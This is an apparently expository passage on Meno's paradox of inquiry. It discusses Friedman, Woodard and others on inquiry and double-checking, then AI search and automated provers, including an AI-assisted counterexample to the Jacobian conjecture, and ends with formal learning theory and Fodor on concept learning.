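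Friedman (2019), in *Inquiry and Belief*, begins by arguing that an inquirer must aim to settle a question, because actions alone do not make someone an inquirer. An actor preparing for a role could follow a detective who is investigating a bank robbery, knocking on the same doors and making the same telephone calls, without caring who robbed the bank. Friedman thinks that the aim of settling a question consists in an attitude to the question itself, such as curiosity or wondering, which she calls an interrogative attitude. It need not be a desire to know, since a person who learns that she will die if she finds out what is in a box may be very curious about it and still not want to know.

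Friedman then describes three versions of the fictional detective Inspector Morse, each of whom appears to be investigating the murder of a doctor. The first is investigating as usual. The second committed the murder and is pretending to investigate. The third is innocent, but he is also pretending, because an enemy has planted false memories that make him believe he did it. Only the first Morse is wondering who killed the doctor. The third does not *know* the answer, because his answer is false, but believing it is enough to stop him from wondering.

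Friedman draws a rule from these cases, "Don't Believe and Inquire": one ought not to inquire into a question while believing a complete answer to it. A complete answer settles the whole question. If someone asks who in a café is drinking tea, "the person at the corner table" is only a partial answer unless it also covers everyone else. The rule allows inquirers to believe partial answers, so Socrates and Meno may believe that virtue is good while they look for what it is.

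Friedman allows that someone can believe an answer to a question and still inquire into it. For example, someone may know where her keys are, forget for a moment, and wonder where they are. But Friedman considers the combination incoherent, like believing two things that contradict each other. It also sounds wrong to say, "Morse killed the doctor, but I wonder who killed the doctor." On her view, the second premise of Socrates's dilemma is too strong, but it is close to a true claim about how we ought to think.

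In another way Friedman goes further than Socrates, because her rule applies to belief as well as knowledge. If she is right, the boy, who ends the geometry lesson with only a true belief, should not go on asking *which* line doubles the square unless he first gives up that belief. He can still ask *why* it is the diagonal, because he has no answer to that yet. This fits Plato's view that an explanation turns true belief into knowledge.

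Whitcomb (2017), in *One Kind of Asking*, defends a similar rule for questions asked aloud, that one should ask only if one does not know the answer. He imagines someone sincerely asking, "Am I the only omniscient being?", which an omniscient being would already know. Whitcomb claims only that one kind of asking follows this rule. Socrates knows how to double a square and so breaks the rule throughout the lesson, which means his questions to the boy must be of some other kind. Philosophers also disagree about what makes a question genuine. Lani Watson concluded from a survey of people's intuitions that a genuine question is one that seeks information, while Flamini (2026), in *On asking*, argues that the survey results support a theory based on the speaker's aim.

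### Double-checking

The obvious objection to Friedman's rule is that sensible people check things they already know. Woodard's *Why Double-Check?* defends this practice. A student called Riley solves an equation, comes to know that *x* = 15, and then puts 15 back into the equation to make sure. Biologists who know from light microscopes that blood platelets contain dense bodies look again with an electron microscope. Because the two instruments work on different physical principles, an error in one is unlikely to turn up in the other. Checking can make someone more certain of an answer she already knows, give her better evidence for it, or make her less likely to abandon it later.

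Woodard counts only some second looks as double-checking. Eliza is certain that she bought cinema tickets, and looks up the confirmation only to reassure an anxious friend. She is in the same position as the Morse who pretends to investigate. Gwenyth thinks that she bought tickets, and looks up the confirmation to make sure for herself. Woodard claims that someone in Gwenyth's position can inquire while knowing the answer.

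Friedman anticipated the objection. She allows double-checking, but thinks a fully rational person drops her belief before reopening the question. Woodard replies with an example of two students in a mathematics exam who both know the answers. Alysha prepared well and has time to check hers, while Brad didn't prepare well and has no time to check. If checking means giving up one's belief, Alysha stops knowing her answers while she checks and Brad goes on knowing his, so being careful leaves her worse off, which would be odd.

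One could also say that double-checkers are really asking whether they *know* the answer, which is a different question. Woodard responds that this does not fit Riley, who is thinking about *x* and not about her own state of mind.

Woodard's position is stronger, though the two sides are closer than they appear. Weatherson (2024), in *Inquiry*, suggests that an inquirer may deliberately set aside something she knows. Riley has to do this, because checking the answer while assuming that *x* is 15 would be worthless. Friedman describes a double-checker as putting her belief "on hold", which sounds much the same. The two sides still disagree about whether a belief on hold is still a belief. Alysha would give her answer without hesitation if the examiner asked for it halfway through her check, which suggests that she still believes it.

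Philosophers who accept double-checking disagree about what it implies for the aim of inquiry. Haziza (2023), in *Inquiring and Making Sure*, argues that the aim can still be knowledge, because a double-checker is making sure that she has it, and it can be rational to pursue an aim one has already achieved. Beddor (2024), in *Inquiry beyond knowledge*, thinks we have to choose between two attractive ideas: that inquiry aims at knowledge, and that people can know things without being absolutely certain of them. He gives up the first and proposes that inquirers aim to have the best possible degrees of confidence. Falbo, in *Inquiry for the Mistaken and Confused*, sets a more lenient standard, which rules out an inquiry when the inquirer can rationally be sure that it will not improve her position.

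If Woodard is right, the second premise of the dilemma is false even when "know" means having the answer, and a knower's search can still have a point. Meno could fairly reply that this does not help him, because checking makes people more secure in an answer they already have, and he has none.

### What it takes to grasp a question

Meno's difficulty is with the other half of the dilemma, where the searcher has the question but not the answer. Philosophers of language often treat a question as a set of possible answers. If a café has three customers, each either drinking tea or not, then "Who is drinking tea?" has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible complete answers. A person understands the question if she can tell what would count as an answer.

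In other cases nobody could list the possible answers in advance. *Hope and Understanding* (Gibbions 2000) distinguishes two ways of looking for what something really is. A researcher may start from a description, such as "the cause of cancer", and look for whatever fits it, or start from a group of examples and look for the feature they share. Gibbions thinks the search for virtue is more like the second, since Socrates and Meno assume they can pick out examples of virtue. To grasp their question, they need some idea of which cases to explain and what sort of feature would explain them, but they don't need to be able to list the candidates.

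We can understand a question without having any way to test an answer to it. Everybody understands the question of whether Socrates sneezed on his tenth birthday and knows that the answer is yes or no, but no evidence survives to tell us which. Understanding a question also doesn't guarantee that anyone will pursue it. Inan (2016), in *Curiosity and Ignorance*, argues that awareness of our own ignorance leads us to inquire only when it makes us curious enough. That would explain why being numbed spurred on the boy but not Meno.

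People can also wrongly think that their question has a true answer. In the 1880s physicists tried to measure how fast the earth moves through the ether, a substance that they thought carried light. There is no ether, so no speed was the right answer, but they learned a great deal by looking. Falbo opposes rules that forbid inquiry into such questions. Meno may have been right at the start, when he listed different virtues for different people, and there may be no single thing that all these virtues share. On her view, Socrates could still reasonably look for one, as long as he had no good reason to be sure that he would learn nothing by trying.

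## Search and learning in artificial intelligence

Someone who understands a question may still face far more possible answers than she could ever try. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), Newell and Simon explain how computer programs deal with this problem and offer their explanation as an answer to Plato. They quote Meno's questions and suggest that a generator of possible solutions and a test for recognizing correct ones can explain what Plato explained by knowledge from a previous life.

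### Where a program's guidance comes from

A searcher that can recognise a solution may still have too many candidates to test. Any chess program can recognise checkmate, but nobody has a procedure that generates only winning moves. With 30 moves to choose from at each turn, the next six turns can go 30⁶, or 729 million, ways. For Newell and Simon, a program is intelligent to the extent that it produces good candidates early and so avoids most of this search.

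They illustrate this with simple equations such as 7*x* + 3 = 2*x* + 20. A program that tried the whole numbers in turn would never solve this one, because *x* is 3.4. A better generator changes the equation itself:

1. There is an unwanted 2*x* on the right, so subtract 2*x* from both sides: 5*x* + 3 = 20.
2. There is an unwanted 3 on the left, so subtract 3 from both sides: 5*x* = 17.
3. There is an unwanted 5 in front of the *x*, so divide both sides by 5: *x* = 3.4.

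At each step the program compares the equation with the target form, "*x* = some number", and removes one difference, using only operations that leave the solution unchanged. Newell and Simon see "no mystery" about the source of the guiding information, since it all came from the task.

A program can search better than chance only if the task has a structure that the program can detect. If the solutions to a problem were scattered at random, no searcher could do better than any other, except by luck. Socrates made a similar assumption when he said that all nature is akin, so that someone who has recollected one thing can go on to find the rest.

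But the programmer already knew that it is safe to subtract the same amount from both sides, and the program did not have to discover it. Newell and Simon leave open how a searcher finds a useful way of representing a problem, which they called "largely unexplored territory". One of their own examples shows how much can depend on the representation. A chessboard has 64 squares, and 32 tiles, each the size of two squares, will cover it. If someone cuts off two diagonally opposite corners, can 31 tiles cover the remaining 62 squares? Trying every arrangement would take almost for ever, but the answer is no, because the missing corners have the same colour and every tile covers one square of each colour. Polanyi's idea of an intimation, a sense that certain facts belong together, seems to fit the discovery of such representations best.

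### Provers that learn where to look

The rules in the algebra example are easy to write down, but many later programs learn their guidance instead. Chuma and colleagues contrast Deep Blue with AlphaGo. Deep Blue, an IBM program, beat the world chess champion in 1997 using rules that people had written. AlphaGo beat a leading Go player in 2016 using neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable numbers, or weights, that are set during training. The networks estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win, and the rules of Go determined who had won.

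AlphaProof Nexus applies the same division of labour to mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests simpler programs on similar problems, describes how the search works:

1. The system keeps a collection of unfinished proofs, with the gaps marked.
2. A language model takes one of them and edits it, while Lean reports any errors.
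3. The model can pass a gap to AlphaProof, a separate program that searches for a sequence of Lean steps to fill it.
4. The search ends when a proof has no gaps left and passes a final check.

The proof checker Lean only accepts or rejects a proof, so it doesn't show which failed attempt came closest. To decide which attempts to develop, AlphaProof Nexus uses additional models to compare unfinished proofs in pairs for plausibility, clarity and novelty, then converts the results into ratings like those used in chess. Chuma and colleagues report that the system's most capable version proved 9 of 353 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős and 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences. By late 2026, AI had also helped to refute the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra.

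Chuma and colleagues take these results to confirm that a test and a generator are enough to solve open problems. But the guidance is in the model's weights, and nobody can put it into words, which Simon expected to be possible.

A defender of Simon can reply that the weights are just numbers that anyone can print. Chuma and colleagues answer that people cannot use a printout as a rule. Someone who hears "start with the edges" can apply it to another jigsaw, or see when to ignore it. But nobody can look through the printed weights, find the judgement that made a system abandon one line of proof, change it for a reason, and see what the search would then have kept.

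This is closer to Polanyi's picture than to Simon's, but it does not rescue the argument Polanyi drew from the *Meno*, because people had stated these problems exactly before the search began. The guidance also has a known source, which is training. AlphaProof, for instance, trained on some eighty million formal statements. Researchers may also learn to describe in words what such networks do, in which case the guidance is tacit only in Turner's weak sense that nobody has stated it yet.

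The comparison with Meno does not extend to the choice of problem, because people selected the conjectures and translated them into Lean, whereas Socrates and Meno had no one to give them a test for accounts of virtue. Experts had to check that the translations meant the same as the originals. Some did not, and a prover can then correctly answer a different question from the one intended.

### A counterexample that was hard to find and easy to check

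In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. He had used Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another by addition and multiplication. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is a constant other than zero, the map keeps neighbouring points apart everywhere. According to the conjecture, another polynomial map can then always undo it.

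Alpöge's map turns three numbers (*x*, *y*, *z*) into three others, and its determinant is −2 everywhere. But it sends three different points to the same place:

| Starting point | Result |
|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | (−1/4, 0, 0) |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | (−1/4, 0, 0) |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | (−1/4, 0, 0) |

The result alone doesn't identify the point it came from, so no map can undo this one. The check takes minutes by hand. For example, the last of the three formulas is 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*, which gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 for the second point. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the counterexample with a proof checker within about a day.

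Finding the map was hard. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao points out that the determinant of such a map would normally contain more than a thousand terms that vary from point to point. All of them have to cancel, but a typical formula of this kind has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He thought it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map. For 87 years mathematicians had known exactly what would count as a counterexample, but they had lacked a good enough generator of candidates.

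In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Van den Essen (2026) tries to show that a person could have found the map by following a rule. He had worked on the conjecture since 1985, and it was not clear to him how the AI-assisted search had found it. His rule is to make the simplest choice at every step. If a map can be undone, none of its formulas can be a product of simpler ones, so he begins with a formula that is such a product, *x*(1 + *xy* + *x*²*z*). He keeps the other two formulas as simple as he can and works out their coefficients by requiring the determinant to be constant. The result is essentially Alpöge's map.

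The rule "make the simplest choice" seems to support Simon, since anyone can state it, but van den Essen applied it from a starting point that the answer itself had suggested, and Meno had no such starting point. Van den Essen chose his first formula after seeing Alpöge's, which has a similar factor. He had also assumed that an even simpler formula was too much to hope for, but that formula turned out to work too.

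### Learning without knowing that one has learned

Anyone who checks Alpöge's map knows that the search for a counterexample is over, but with some other questions the searcher can never be sure she has finished. In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied learning in the limit, in which a learner succeeds by settling on a correct answer after finitely many changes of mind, even if she can never tell that she has done so.

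The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) explains the idea with an ornithologist who wants to know whether all ravens are black and examines them one at a time. After the first black raven she says that they all are, and she changes her mind only if she sees one that is not. If she does see one, she is right from then on. If no such raven ever turns up, she was right from the first bird, at least about all the ravens that anyone will observe.

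If all the ravens are black, though, she never finds out that she is right, because the next one could always be white. A more cautious ornithologist might refuse to answer until the evidence settled the matter. She would never make a mistake, but if all the ravens were black she would never answer. The bold method is better for reaching the truth but worse for knowing when one has reached it.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026) take this as an answer to Meno in *Flood and Harvest*. They think his dilemma is false because "convergence without recognition is possible". In their account, the hypothesis class, which is the set of answers the learner can consider from the start, plays the role that recollection played for Plato.

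They also discuss a more modest goal than finding the answer, which is to produce correct examples of something without identifying it. Suppose that a learner sees numbers from a hidden set. She knows that the set contains all the even numbers and either the first few odd numbers or all of them. Someone who wanted to confuse her could proceed as follows:

1. Show her even numbers and the number 1 until she guesses that 1 is the only odd number in the set.
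2. Show her 3 as well, and continue until she guesses that 1 and 3 are the only odd ones.
3. Add 5, then 7, and so on for ever.

If she never makes one of these guesses, she fails on the set it describes. If she makes all of them, every number eventually appears, so the hidden set contains all the numbers, and she never settles on that answer. So no method of guessing can succeed on every set in this class. Yet she can easily name new members of any hidden set in the class by choosing even numbers she has not yet seen.

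She can do this only because she knew at the start that every candidate contains the even numbers. Li and colleagues agree that without some such prior acquaintance "the paradox simply holds". This concedes a good deal to Meno, because a searcher must already have a range of possible answers that includes the right one, and the theory does not explain where she got it. Kepler, in Freedman's story, would have gone on fitting circles to the orbit of Mars for ever if his range of possible answers had not included the right curve.

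Even so, having a hypothesis class requires much less than the prior knowledge Plato attributed to the soul. In his account the soul had once known the answer, whereas the ornithologist only needs to be able to consider it.

The other concession concerns Meno's third question, how an inquirer could tell that he had found what he was looking for. The reply is that he may not be able to tell, but can still find it. This refutes the claim that inquiry cannot reach the truth, but it does not answer the objection about recognition. The ornithologist also has an advantage over Socrates and Meno, because people agree on the colour of a raven in front of them but dispute whether a particular act is virtuous.

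### What a proof checker cannot tell

Li and colleagues mainly address a different problem, that a searcher may fail to recognise whether a true statement is worth having. They wrote a short program that produced a grand-looking equation involving π, the golden ratio and the Riemann zeta function. A computer verified it at once. Each of the impressive parts simplifies to something trivial, and the whole equation reduces to 1 + 1 = 2.

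One of their theorems explains why a proof checker cannot help a learner tell which statements are valuable. Suppose two mathematicians accept the same proofs but disagree about which theorems are valuable. The checker gives the same verdicts whichever of them is right, so the learner has to work out whose view to adopt from examples of valuable mathematics, such as the published literature. A checker can still keep false statements out of the learner's output, but a program that tries to cover all the valuable statements by listing everything valid will also list endless trivia.

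The theorem is about what a learner can guarantee in the long run, and Li and colleagues do not offer it as a measurement of any existing system. It also assumes that nobody shows the learner valid statements labelled as worthless. Mathematicians often give each other such labels, and they would make the learner's task easier. But the labels would be a further source of information, which supports the main point that a searcher can use Simon's test to check whether she has solved her problem but needs something else to judge whether the problem was a good one.

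### Can anyone learn a new concept by testing a guess?

If a learner can only consider the answers in her hypothesis class, it is natural to ask how she could ever acquire the concepts needed for a new one. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that she could not do so by learning. Deigan (2021), in *Don’t Trust Fodor’s Guide in Monte Carlo*, sets out the argument, which runs like this for a child and the concept *magnetic*:

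1. To learn the concept by testing hypotheses, the child must consider a hypothesis about magnetic things.
2. If she considers such a hypothesis, she is able to think about magnetic things.
3. If she is able to think about magnetic things, she already has the concept.
4. But nobody can learn a concept that she already has.
5. Therefore the child cannot learn the concept by testing hypotheses.

Fodor also held that learning a concept could only mean testing hypotheses, so he concluded that nobody learns concepts. Concepts might be innate, or people might acquire them in some way that does not count as learning.

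One could reject the fourth step and say, as Plato does on some readings, that people learn what they had all along. Deigan thinks this would not change the substance of Fodor's conclusion, and instead rejects the second step, because doing something once does not show that one is able to do it. A terrible golfer may hit a hole-in-one thanks to a tree and a gust of wind and still not be able to hit holes-in-one. Similarly, a child might think a thought by chance without having the ability to think it.

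Deigan finds a way for a learner to gain a new concept in a computer model of learning by Ullman, Goodman and Tenenbaum. The model makes a random change to a theory, keeps the new version if it predicts the observations better, and usually goes back to the old one if it predicts them worse. Suppose a child begins with a theory on which there are magnets, which attract each other, and other things, which attract nothing. She then notices that paper clips stick to magnets but not to each other. A random change produces a theory with a third kind of thing, which magnets attract but which does not attract its own kind. This fits what she has seen, so she keeps the theory and goes on using it. On Deigan's view, she gains the concept only at this point, when she becomes able to think about magnetic things whenever she likes.

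Someone might object that the third kind of thing must have been among the child's possible hypotheses from the start. Ullman and his co-authors grant that Fodor was, in a sense, right about this. Deigan replies that the child builds the theory when she needs it instead of picking it ready-made from her mind, much as English speakers can build a sentence they have never thought of before. This is a good reply, but it means that she must start with rules that can build the theory, including a rule for introducing new terms.

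A harder objection is that the child has to test the new theory against her observations, which takes more than luck. Deigan compares her to a bad golfer whose ball lands by luck a foot from the hole. He can make the easy putt that remains, but this does not show that he was able to play the whole hole that well. Likewise, the child may be able to test the theory once she has hit on it by chance, but still be unable to come up with it again.

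Deigan accepts that whether children are like this is an empirical question. Some learners might be able to repeat a thought at will after having it once, before testing it. They would then have acquired the concept through the lucky guess, and testing would show them only whether it was useful. Fodor could accept that, because he never denied that people can acquire concepts by luck.
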